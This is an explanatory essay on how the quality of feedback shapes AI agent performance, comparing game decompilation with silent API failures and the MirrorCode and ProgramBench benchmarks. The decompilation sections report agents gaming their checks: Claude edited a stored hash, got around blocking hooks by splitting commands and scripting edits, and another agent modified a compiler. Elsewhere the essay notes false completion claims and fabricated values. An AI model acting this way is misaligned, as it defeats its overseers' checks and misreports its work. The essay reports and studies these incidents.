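# Why AI agents do well when every attempt is checked at once, and badly when failures are silent and delayed

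## The feedback loop and two contrasting tasks

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, using tools to act, reading the results, and acting again. The model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. With tools, it can also edit files, run commands, search databases and book travel.

AI agents do well on some tasks and badly on others, and the difficulty of the task does not obviously explain the difference. An agent can rewrite part of an old video game so that the new version matches the original byte for byte. A similar agent may struggle with a running system whose results are slowly getting worse if no error message points to the reason. One explanation starts with the feedback loop, meaning what the agent learns after each action and how soon.

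### Propose, run, observe, revise

A language model only produces text. A separate piece of software, the harness, gives the model its tools, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt, which is the text the model reads. The model proposes an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so the model can use the result to revise its next step. A single request may take hundreds of these cycles. They stop when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool.

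The model can observe only what the harness puts in the prompt. If a command goes wrong and the output doesn't show it, the model has no evidence of the failure. The loop also ends when the model sends its final message, whether or not the work is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight, though success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. A false completion claim is an agent's report that a task is done when it isn't.

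The word "harness" also has broader meanings. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) starts from a definition that includes everything in an agent except the model, and Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, includes the specifications, quality checks and guidance that people build around the agent. The narrow sense, the software that runs actions and returns results, is the useful one for tracing feedback because all feedback passes through that software. The harness also affects how to read test scores because, as Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

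### Checks, and the failures they miss

An attempt is one candidate solution or change that can be checked. A check, which researchers also call a verifier or oracle, is any procedure that determines whether an attempt is right. It may be a compiler, a test suite, a second language model or a person. Some checks compare the attempt with a reference output, which is the known correct result. Others have no reference output and test for something weaker, such as whether the program runs without crashing.

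When a check fails an attempt, it can produce an error signal, which is information that reaches the agent and shows that the attempt is wrong or where it is wrong. A warning in a log file that neither the agent nor the harness opens is not an error signal, because it never reaches the agent.

A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error signal. A delayed failure shows up only after the agent has taken further actions. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

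For delay without silence, suppose an agent changes a server program and forgets to delete its temporary files. Everything works. A week later the disk fills up and the program crashes with a plain message about lack of space. Nothing about that failure is quiet. But the agent has made thirty other changes in the meantime, and the message identifies the full disk without identifying the change that filled it. (The number of intervening actions matters more here than the number of hours. If the agent simply waits an hour for a slow test, it still knows which change the verdict is about.)

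A failure can also be silent without being delayed. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes an agent that queries a catalogue for the number of samples that meet two conditions. It sends the query through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. The documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name, so the API ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The reply comes back at once with a wrong total and status code 200, the web's standard code for success. Waiting would not help, because no later event is due to expose the error. The researchers sent plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them failed silently on at least one. Some counts were up to 691 times too large.

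Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated indicators stayed green. Wu picked the incidents because they were silent, so they show how long such failures can last but not how common they are. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems made of several agents, about 75% of the recorded failures were plausible-looking but unusable answers with no explicit error.

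Silent failures also harm later work. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) contrasts an agent that admits the data is unavailable with one that makes up a value. Without that admission, whoever receives the value has no reason to look for the data elsewhere.

### Six ways in which feedback can differ

Speed is how soon a check shows whether an attempt worked. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* reports that tests and type checkers take milliseconds to seconds, fast enough to run on every change. Reviews by a language model take longer and cost more, and some problems show up only when monitoring a live system.

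Exactness is how strictly a check judges the cases it tries. If a program sorts a list, a check that the output has the right length will pass a badly sorted list, but a comparison with the correctly sorted list will not. Coverage is the share of relevant inputs and conditions that a check tries. The comparison could be exact and still never try an empty list.

An error signal can be correct but nearly useless if it has poor localisation, meaning that it does not narrow down where or why the fault occurred. A line number with the expected and actual values narrows the search to a small part of the program, while "The build failed" could mean a fault anywhere in it.

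Noise is variation in the verdict on the same attempt. A compiler gives the same verdict every time, but a language model acting as judge may not. Noise also slows feedback, because the agent has to repeat a noisy check before it can trust the verdict.

The last property is whether the agent can discard a failed attempt without lasting consequences. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Agentic Loops* (2026), an essay on why coding agents work, observes that a programmer can revert a bad patch, but that a bad database migration or financial trade is harder to undo. When failures have no lasting consequences, an agent can be wrong dozens of times on the way to an answer.

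### A function with a known answer

A compiler turns the source code people write into the machine instructions a processor runs. Owners of old games usually have only the instructions. In matching decompilation, enthusiasts write new source code, typically in the language C, that compiles to exactly the original instructions.

*Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, a developer's account from 2025, describes how an agent decompiles a racing game called Snowboard Kids 2. The agent gets one function of the game and a tool that compiles a candidate, compares it with the original and scores the match from 0 to 100%. It builds a first version, finds a place where the instructions differ, writes down why it thinks they differ, puts its correction in a new numbered file and builds again. The developer asks for small changes because an agent that fixed everything at once would see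 the score drop and have too many possible causes to sort through.

One function in that account has only eleven instructions. It reads a number, raises it to four if it is lower than four, and passes it to another function. Suppose the agent's C code tests for "at most four" where the original tested for "less than four". The two versions behave identically, because four stays four either way. But the compiler would normally produce a comparison with five instead of four, and the agent would see that one instruction marked as different within seconds.

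This check is therefore stricter than a test of behaviour. *Decaf* (2026), a study of decompilation by language models, uses both standards, running test cases to approximate whether the new function does the same thing and separately checking whether the bytes match. A byte match requires the original compiler, or a good guess at it. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a harness that also reports how much of the function matches before the first difference and where that difference lies, which localises the error about as precisely as possible.

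In the 2025 account, agents were still assistants to a person doing the decompiling. By October 2026, agents had helped one developer match 83% of the functions in a 2009 shooter game, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

### An import job that gets slightly worse

The contrasting task is hypothetical. A company copies customer records from an outside service every night. Its import job sends one request per customer, four at a time, and takes ten hours. The company asks an agent to scale up the job, and it raises the number of simultaneous requests to forty. All tests pass, but they run against a stand-in for the service that answers every request no matter how fast the requests arrive.

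When traffic exceeds a limit, the real service throttles the job, refusing requests until traffic drops. Some of the throttled replies are empty but marked as successful. The job treats an empty reply as a customer with no records and moves on to the next customer. In the morning, a report shows that the job's success rate, here the share of imports that are correct, has fallen from 95% to 92%. The 8% that failed still includes the original 5%, which had problems such as malformed dates.

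Real services come close to this. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* warns that a program over its main limit still gets status 200, with an error message inside the reply. According to AWS's *batch_get_item* documentation, a request for many items from the database service DynamoDB completes successfully if at least one item is retrieved, and a separate field lists the items left unread. Both services disclose the problem, but the failure is silent for a job that checks only the status and the records.

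Sometimes the reply doesn't disclose the failure at all. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial directory of people for the job level "vp" and got 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned zero, again with status 200 and no error. An agent cannot tell from an empty reply alone whether nothing matched or the server failed to interpret the query.

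Experimenting on the import job is also risky. The obvious way to test whether traffic is the problem is to send more of it, but GitHub may ban a program that keeps making requests while over its limit.

| Property | Rewriting one function | Scaling up the import job |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds, before the next attempt | The next morning, perhaps after further changes |
| Exactness | Every instruction must match | The job accepts any reply marked as successful |
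| Localisation | The individual instructions that differ | One percentage for the whole night's work |
| Noise | The same code gets the same verdict | The rate moves from night to night without any change to the job |
| Coverage | Identical instructions behave alike on every input | The tests never exceed the service's limit |
| Cost of a failed attempt | One unwanted file | Missing records, used-up quota, possibly a ban |

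The import job is worse in every row of the table, which makes the contrast clear. But because the tasks differ in every row, if an agent succeeds at one and fails at the other, the table cannot show which property made the difference.

### The thesis

The claim to test is that feedback explains a large part of the gap. For a given model and task, an agent should do better as its feedback becomes faster, more exact, better localised, less noisy and wider in coverage, and as failed attempts use fewer resources and do less damage. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Agentic Loops* makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that feedback turns guessing into search and that a smaller model in a good harness can beat a better model that has only text to work with. Its evidence is examples and toy simulations, which leave the size of the effect open. A rival explanation is that work on live systems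 may simply be harder, or may depend on facts about other companies' servers that the agent cannot find out. Another is that developers may have trained their models mostly on tasks that a computer can check, in which case the gap would persist in any harness.

Feedback is a matter of degree, and neither running example fits neatly at one extreme. The goal in the decompilation account is C code that a 1990s programmer might plausibly have written, with sensible names and structures, but the byte comparison gives no error signal when matching code is ugly. The import job could count empty replies and stop when there are suddenly too many. With the same service, limit and model, the agent would then learn about the problem within minutes of causing it.

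## How comparison with a reference turns guesses into search

When an agent gets a function from an old game wrong, comparing its version with the original shows the agent where to look next. The wrong version is never added, so the mistake doesn't harm the project.

Rejecting wrong candidates matters more as a project grows. If an agent gets each function right 99% of the time and nothing checks its work, the chance that 100 functions are all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Nobody would know which ones were wrong, and the agent might repeat a mistake in every similar function it writes later. Comparing each candidate with the reference lets the agent reject a wrong one after losing only a few minutes.

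The agent can also use a match to decide when to stop, which models judge poorly on their own. gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, a post in a developer's newsletter, describes an agent that could compile its code and look at the resulting instructions, but couldn't run the comparison tool before submitting an attempt. It looked for differences by reading, and often wrongly concluded that it had a perfect match. Some checks don't always give a definite answer. SymDec, a repair agent in *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026), compares the outputs of the recompiled program and the original for the same inputs, and one of its three possible verdicts is "inconclusive".

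### Thirty attempts at one in ten

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 30, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

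The 96% is the chance that at least one of the thirty answers is right. An agent without a check would have to choose one of them, and a random choice would be right 10% of the time, the same as a single attempt. So the whole gain from 10% to 96% depends on being able to recognise the right answer.

Real attempts are not independent, because whatever made the first one fail often affects the second too. The model may repeat the same mistake, or the function may be too hard for it. Suppose p is 0.2 for half the functions in a game and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.1, but thirty attempts now succeed on only about 50% of the functions, and a thousand attempts would do no better.

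SRE-Bench, a test of how well agents can analyse compiled programs, shows how large the effect can be. Zhang (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, describes how experts wrote 19 private programs for it and turned them into 262 compiled versions, with questions that a program can grade. According to Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of the challenges on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If the attempts had been independent, four of them would have solved 96%. The newer GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. Put another way, three more attempts rescued less than a third of Sol's failures but more than nine tenths of Astra's. Repetition helps with failures that are partly bad luck, and most of Sol's were not. (Zhang measured only 31.5% for Sol, so OpenAI's set-up presumably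 differed.)

A good error signal raises p, the chance of success, from one attempt to the next. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). At a steady 10%, at least one of five attempts succeeds 41% of the time. If the agent learns enough from each failure to add ten percentage points, going from 10% to 50%, that rises to 85%.

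### What a list of differences adds to a verdict

A "fail" with no detail rules out only one candidate. Suppose a function has ten places, each of which the original programmer could plausibly have written in four ways. There are 4^10 combinations, a little over a million, and an agent that is told only "no match" may have to try most of them. If it can see which places differ, it can settle each one separately. It has at most three more versions to try at each place, so it needs no more than 30 further builds.

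In this idealised case, a match percentage would work nearly as well if the agent changed one place at a time, because the score would rise whenever it found the right version. This is one reason to make the small changes that *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* calls for.

But compilers don't treat the ten places independently. A processor holds the values it is working on in a small number of slots called registers, and the compiler assigns them based on the whole function, so an extra variable near the end can change the registers used at the top. The list of differences shows where the instructions are wrong, but the line of C that caused the error may be some distance away. A correct change can also lower the score.

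The agent also has to understand the result of each check. Lewis found that Claude, Anthropic's model, tended to misread build results, so he made the build script print a message telling Claude that the build had failed and that new warnings or a wrong checksum count as failures. He reports that clear messages from the tools helped far more than better instructions in the prompt.

### What counts as a match

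A byte match, down to the choice of registers, requires the original compiler and settings, which are often unknown. For Snowboard Kids 2, Lewis inferred from patterns in the instructions that the developers probably used version 2.7.2 of the GCC compiler. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes the same problem for Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a Game Boy Advance game from July 2001. It rules out two popular compilers released after the game, tries one that other Game Boy Advance projects use, and keeps it once simple functions match with clean C code.

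Even a byte comparison can miss errors. When a compiler builds one function on its own, it doesn't yet know the final addresses of the other code and data the function refers to, so a simple comparison skips those bytes. Code that calls the wrong function could therefore pass. tangOS decomps, a group decompiling Super Mario 64 DS, has a second tool that fills in the final addresses and compares again.

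### Snowboard Kids 2, from a quarter to the whole game

*The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (2025) describes how Chris Lewis automated his work decompiling Snowboard Kids 2. At first he picked the functions himself and brought in an agent when he got stuck. He then switched to a script that picks the easiest remaining function, hands it to Claude, and moves on when Claude has matched it or given up. He first estimated difficulty with a rough formula based on the number of instructions and branches, and later fitted the weights to a few hundred recorded successes and failures.

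Claude saved each match to the project's history immediately, so that later mistakes could not undo it. It was supposed to give up after ten attempts without progress, but it sometimes continued for dozens. The script could run unattended for more than eight hours, and Lewis made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. The share of matched code rose from about 25% to 58%.

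Then the easy functions ran out. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis describes getting from there to about 75%, mainly by changing the order of the work. The script now picked a function that closely resembled one Claude had already matched, rather than the easiest one, so that Claude had an example of how this game's C code turned into instructions. The check stayed the same, but the quality of the guesses, p, improved.

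Of the functions that Claude matched, 85% took 28 attempts or fewer. (A constant p of about 6.5% would give the same figure.) Lewis had set a limit of 30 attempts. When he relaxed it and let the script retry failed functions, a few more matched, including one that took 87 attempts. But the retries used so many tokens, the units of text that models read and write and providers charge for, that he stopped them.

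Progress flattened in early January 2026 with 157 functions left. Lewis later got that down to 124 and wondered whether the project had stalled for good. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, he announced that every function had matching C code, a little under two years after the project began in September 2024. Other people in the decompilation community did much of the work on the last ten functions, and the most effective model on those was OpenAI's Codex 5.5. Lewis writes that the community mattered more than any model. Some of the matches still rely on fragments of assembly code to make the compiler produce the right output, and many functions still have meaningless generated names. Lewis reports in *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled* that he has since begun on the first Snowboard Kids.

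### Sixty functions, twelve attempts each

Lewis's percentages come from a project whose tools, models and remaining functions kept changing. The gambiconf benchmark keeps all three fixed. It uses 30 functions from Sonic Advance 3 and 30 from Animal Forest, a Nintendo 64 game, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard functions. Conventional decompiling software tries each function first. If that fails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets up to twelve attempts, and after each failure it receives the compiler's errors and a report of the differences. The author ran the whole benchmark three times.

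On average, the system matched 74% of the 60 functions. The outcome was the same in all three runs for 53 of them, including twelve that failed every time, as would be expected if attempts at the same function are correlated. Luck had much more effect on how many attempts a function took than on whether it matched at all.

Nearly half of Claude's matches came on its first attempt. If a function was still unmatched after three attempts, its chance of ever matching fell to about one in four, or roughly 3% for each remaining attempt. Claude had already matched the easy functions by then, so the drop doesn't show that feedback was useless. But the logs also show that Claude ignored feedback, submitting code identical to an earlier attempt 49 times. In one run on one function, nine of its twelve attempts repeated the first.

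Some of the twelve functions failed purely because of time limits. Anthropic's service slowed to a fifth of its earlier speed during the benchmark, and Claude had to submit unfinished code when its time ran out. On other functions, Claude produced code that compiled but never matched the reference.

gambiconf's *Fable 5* later tests a stronger model, Anthropic's Fable 5, on the same functions. It matched five of the twelve that Sonnet never had, even though it had only six attempts at each. All its matches came within the first three attempts. It cost 3.5 to 4.6 times as much as Sonnet on comparable functions. Both models got the same feedback, so the choice of model still matters when feedback is good, because good feedback gives a model more chances to use the ability it has.

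### What still failed under an exact check

When Lewis's project slowed down in early 2026, large functions were one of the main obstacles. Claude more or less gave up at once on anything over 1,000 instructions. Long functions are probably so much harder because every instruction has to match. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each instruction right, it would match an 11-instruction function 90% of the time and a 1,000-instruction function about once in 23,000 attempts. Long functions seem to be an obstacle in the Super Mario 64 DS project too, where tangOS decomps reports matches for about 98% of the functions but only about 91% of the code, so the unmatched functions must be several times longer than average.

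Graphics code was hard for a different reason. Nintendo 64 games draw by sending lists of commands to a graphics chip, and programmers usually wrote those commands with macros, shorthand that the compiler expands into longer code. Macros can contain other macros, and the compiler rearranges the expanded code. The comparison can show the agent that a number is wrong, but not which macro would make it right, so the agent has to work that out. Lewis gave Claude a reference guide to the commands and a tool for decoding them. Both helped a great deal, but graphics-heavy functions remained among the hardest.

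Claude also failed on matrix and vector calculations, and Lewis doesn't know why. One function computes an inverse square root in only 86 instructions. Lewis knew exactly what it did, but for months neither he nor Claude could match it.

Sometimes the target itself was wrong. The software that split the game's code into functions for the Klonoa project made mistakes in places, leaving a "function" that had no ending and ran into the next. No ordinary C function compiles to such a fragment, and according to gambiconf, an agent that gets one will either fail or cheat. In other places the software mistook stored data for instructions, which filled the list of differences with false ones that hid the real ones. The project had matched 51% of the game's code when its author described it, and the remaining functions were the harder ones.

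### A better score and a worse match

Claude could often get a function to a 99.9% match but no further. The last difference might depend on the order of two statements or on whether a temporary variable exists, and there can be thousands of variations to try. A tool called decomp-permuter makes random small changes to C code, millions if necessary, and searches for versions that come closer to the original. Lewis let Claude use it on functions already more than 95% matched.

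It raised the scores, but often by moving the code further from a clean match. Suppose Claude's version of a function includes a call that is also in the original, but the registers around the call are wrong. Deleting the call loses a couple of correct instructions but might happen to make twenty others match, which raises the score. The call has to go back in eventually, though, and then those twenty instructions go wrong again.

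Claude made this worse by treating the permuter's strange code as a clue about the original. It built further changes around that code and fell into what Lewis calls "doom loops", using up tokens without making progress. He tried a few times to restrain the permuter and then removed it.

The gambiconf benchmark got better results from the same program, the permuter. It ran in the background on Claude's best code, and the harness used its output only if it was a perfect match, so Claude never saw the versions in between. Over the three runs of Animal Forest, the permuter helped to match seven functions. The comparison with Lewis's project isn't clean, because the permuter's designers built it for the compiler that Animal Forest uses. Still, it suggests that a partial score that can mislead does little harm if the agent acts only on the final result.

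Another option is a score that is harder to inflate. The harness in *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how much of the function matches before the first difference, and it accepts a change only if the measured result improves. Deleting a call can't raise that score past the point where the call belongs. But a nearly finished function can still get a very low score if its only mistake is one wrong register in the second instruction.

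### Changing the reference instead of the code

All of this assumes that the agent can't alter the check. Lewis's project verifies the whole game by comparing the hash of each new build with a stored hash of the original. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. At one point Claude couldn't get a function to match, so it changed the stored hash. The comparison no longer rejected errors, so they piled up as they would have with no check, and Lewis had to throw away all the work done after the change.

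He now uses hooks, small programs that the harness runs before it carries out certain actions. They block Claude from editing the hash, skipping the tests when it saves a change, building the game with anything except the approved script, or editing files that other software generates. Claude does these things much less often as a result, but it has sometimes got around the hooks. It ran the steps of a blocked build command one by one, and it wrote a program to edit a file that it couldn't edit directly.

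When the agent on the Klonoa project got stuck, it made its own modified copy of the compiler. The project's author first thought this was justified, because Klonoa is such an early title that its developers might have used an unknown older version. People with more decompilation experience quickly dismissed the modified compiler as a cheat. The benchmark avoided this problem by using a sandbox where Claude could submit C code but change nothing else.

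### A month without the comparison

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using agents to decompile the 2009 shooter game mentioned earlier, first without an exact check and then with one. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game. It started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable.

It was also wrong, because the agents had invented some logic and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory lookups with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer caught some bugs, but nobody had defined what "correct" meant, and if an agent had left a comment defending a departure from the original, the reviewer tended to accept the change without looking at the original. So the agents had feedback during that month, both from the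 reviewer and from the game's steady progress, but that progress misled them and the people in charge.

Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic check that each function matched the original, and thought a simple pass or fail would be enough. After he added a byte-for-byte check, the agents first tried to cheat it, according to Tom's Hardware. By October 2026 the project had 99% of the game's functions, including the 83% that match exactly, and Heumann said the game was fully playable.

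This is the closest the decompilation projects come to a direct test, but the check was not the only thing that changed. Heumann also dropped the goals of modernising the game and moving it to other systems, which had given the agents an excuse to depart from the original. The models also varied, and the number of agents eventually grew from four to 17.

The recent success of decompilation also has explanations that don't involve the check. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes it partly to the "answer key" that the original game provides, but also to better tools and to volunteers who had already spent five or six years on many of the games. Lewis's experience supports the point about volunteers, since functions that had already been matched got him past 58%.

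The models have improved as well. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports on the closure of decomp.dev, a site where projects shared tools and tracked their progress. Its administrator says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can greatly speed up the work with the right guidance. The administrator also says it is now impossible to track which projects people lead and which AI leads, so the Super Mario 64 DS figures are weak evidence about agents in particular. Another complaint is that the site's progress percentages, which once kept volunteers motivated, had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game".

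### When the method carries over

An agent can search in this way without a reference output, as long as the verdict is reliable. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan asked agents to write exploits, programs that use a security flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. The agents targeted a previously unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. QuickJS can't normally open a network connection, so in some tests a connection from QuickJS to the harness showed that the exploit had worked. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits.

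Retries have to be quick and cheap enough to make in large numbers. Most of Heelan's challenges took under an hour, and the hardest took about three hours and $50. Heumann's project, however, used an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens, which he put at about €1,200 through subscriptions but at least $200,000 without them.

The agent also needs a copy of the system that it can safely break. Heelan's agents could crash QuickJS as often as they liked on a private machine and keep the version that worked. An intruder inside someone else's network can't do this, because one mistake may alert the defenders and end the search. Heelan compares this to looking after a company's live systems, where an agent that deletes the main database doesn't get a second attempt. The import job is in between, because a failed nightly run doesn't end the search, but it leaves real records missing and the outside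 service may ban the job.

If the agent relies on a partial score, the score has to rise as the work gets closer to being right. In decompilation, a misleading score wastes tokens, but the final comparison still rejects a wrong result. The import job has no final comparison. If its nightly report counted every reply marked as successful, the agent could send requests faster, get quick, empty replies instead of correct ones, and see the job finish sooner with no drop in its success rate.

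## What happens when the agent must choose what to compare

In matching decompilation, the agent doesn't have to decide which inputs to test, because identical instructions behave the same on every input. In other tasks, the agent can run the original program but can't read its instructions. It can enter a command in both the original and its own version and check whether they print the same thing. Each comparison is still fast and exact, but it covers only one input, so the agent has to choose which inputs to test.

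Suppose an agent is rebuilding a calendar program. It sees that 2020 and 2024 have a 29 February and concludes that every fourth year is a leap year. If it then compares its version with the original for every year from 1901 to 2099, all 199 results will match. The rule is still wrong, because 1900 and 2100 are not leap years. Checking February 1900 would have revealed the mistake at once, but the agent never checks it, so the failure stays silent even though the original returns correct answers in milliseconds.

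Trying more inputs catches some of these mistakes but not others. As with repeated attempts, n random tries all miss a mistake with probability (1 − q)^n, where q is the share of inputs that would expose it. If one input in a hundred exposes the mistake, 300 tries leave about a 5% chance of missing it. That chance is still 99.9% after a million tries if only one input in a billion exposes it. To find a mistake that rare, the agent needs a reason to suspect a particular input, which could come from documentation, knowledge of similar programs or examples chosen by someone else.

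### MirrorCode, where the agent sees most of the tests

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with the AI evaluator METR, an agent has to rebuild a whole program without its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression software and tools for biologists. The agent gets the documentation and a set of example tests, and it can run the original program with any arguments. It can also call a tool that scores its current version on those tests without ending the session. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the agent's version prints exactly what the original prints on every test.

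On average, 34% of the tests are hidden. Epoch AI points out that if the agent could see them all, it could pass by looking up each expected output in a table, without rebuilding anything. The final scoring also happens on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent's version can't call the original and copy its answer.

Rein (2026) presented the first *MirrorCode* results on METR's site in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The best-known case is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one that involved an unusual use of an obscure command for editing dates. That doesn't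 count as a solution under the strict rule, though Epoch AI considers it nearly perfect.

Epoch AI's leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. The agent must write each program in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, and gets three attempts at each version. An attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and last up to seven days. In late June 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Opus 4.7 first, with an average solve rate of 56%.

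Apart from any in a small private set, the original programs are all open source, so the models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents solved some programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore isn't the main explanation for the scores, although it may have raised them.

### ProgramBench, where the agent sees none

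*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same kind of work without showing them any tests. The benchmark has 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can write its version in any language, within 1,000 steps and six hours. A hidden set of tests, 770 for the median program, then grades the result.

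Another agent wrote most of those tests, and it had a large advantage because it could read the source code. It could also measure which lines its tests had not yet run and write new tests to reach them. If a calendar program had a special rule for 1900, the test writer could see the rule and test it, while the agent rebuilding the program would have to think of trying 1900 itself.

Even with that advantage, the tests run only about 82% of the code in jq, a data-processing tool, and about 62% of the code in the PHP interpreter, which is close to the coverage of the developers' own tests. A rebuilt program could pass every hidden test and still be wrong in ways they don't check.

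When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test for even one program. The best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The agents did look for how the original program behaved. In Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks modelled on the benchmark, four of the leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions running it.

Within days, Lieret (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved the first program. BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* identifies it as cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters. With its default reasoning effort, the model missed special cases in how the program reads its colour option. With a higher setting, it first tried more than 40 combinations of options over ten rounds, then wrote its version, made five small corrections and passed everything.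 The extra attempt at exploration cost about two dollars. (The higher setting also gives the model more time to reason about its code, so the exploration may not deserve all the credit.)

The scores have risen since then. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) reports results up to 19 November from its own runs, which use the same harness and limits:

| Model | Programs solved, of 200 | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed |
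|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |

Astra's average test pass rate is only 2.4 percentage points below Fable's, but it solved fewer than a third as many programs. When a program has hundreds of tests, an agent can easily pass most of them and still fail the program because of one option it didn't try.

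Astra also used less than a twentieth as many tokens as Fable, and spent 27 minutes per program when it could have spent six hours. It might have solved more if it had kept looking for differences. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 used more tokens than Fable and solved only 13 programs, so a longer search doesn't help much unless the agent also knows where to look.

### One model on both benchmarks

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% on MirrorCode. It solved nothing on ProgramBench in either the original study or Vals AI's later run. The two benchmarks differ in several ways besides the visible tests, so this gap is not strong evidence that the tests matter.

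| | MirrorCode leaderboard | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Limits for one attempt | 10 billion tokens, seven days | 1,000 steps, six hours |
| Harness | Command line, text editor, scoring tool, summaries of earlier work | Command line |
| Programs | 15, medium and large | 200, from 212 lines to 2.7 million |
| Language | Assigned | The agent's choice |
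| What a test compares | The complete printed output | Selected output, exit codes or files |
| Standard for a solution | Every test | Every test |

Opus 4.7 didn't come close to the budget limits on ProgramBench, so they probably aren't the explanation. It averaged 93 calls to the model and $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree. It seems to have stopped because it thought it had finished. An agent whose own comparisons all match has no reason to continue unless a score on visible tests, such as 80%, shows that it hasn't finished. The visible tests could therefore explain some of the difference in spending. The harness could too, since MirrorCode's summarises earlier work so that the agent can continue past the amount of text the model can normally read.

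The median ProgramBench program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, so program size doesn't explain much. The strictness of the individual tests doesn't explain much either, because MirrorCode compares everything the program prints, while a ProgramBench test may check only for particular strings.

In both benchmarks the agent can run the original program on any input, so it can find the correct output for any case it thinks to try. MirrorCode's visible tests add a list of cases worth trying and a quick way to rerun them after each change. They also resemble the hidden tests, so the agent can see which features will count. The comparison is therefore mainly about coverage, and we can learn little from it about speed or exactness.

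The difference is large and in the direction the thesis predicts, but these two benchmarks can't show how much of it is due to the tests and how much to the budgets, harnesses and choice of programs. Running MirrorCode with and without its visible tests, and changing nothing else, would isolate the effect of the tests. There is also evidence that better feedback isn't always necessary. The best score on ProgramBench rose from 0 to 38 programs in about six months without visible tests, so stronger models can evidently work out many of the right comparisons on their own.

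### The charge that ProgramBench is impossible

An agent can't be expected to reproduce a feature it has no way of discovering. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an essay written when the scores were still near zero, gives the extreme case of a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally until it receives one secret string. An agent could run such a program for years without finding the string. The essay's real example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, whose hidden tests reportedly use two subcommands, including kfreq, that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention.

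Yang and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They reply that the agent can run the original program, so it can discover any behaviour in the tests by running the same command. They also audited all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. If the essay is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case. And although the agent could run the kfreq command, it would first have to guess that the command exists.

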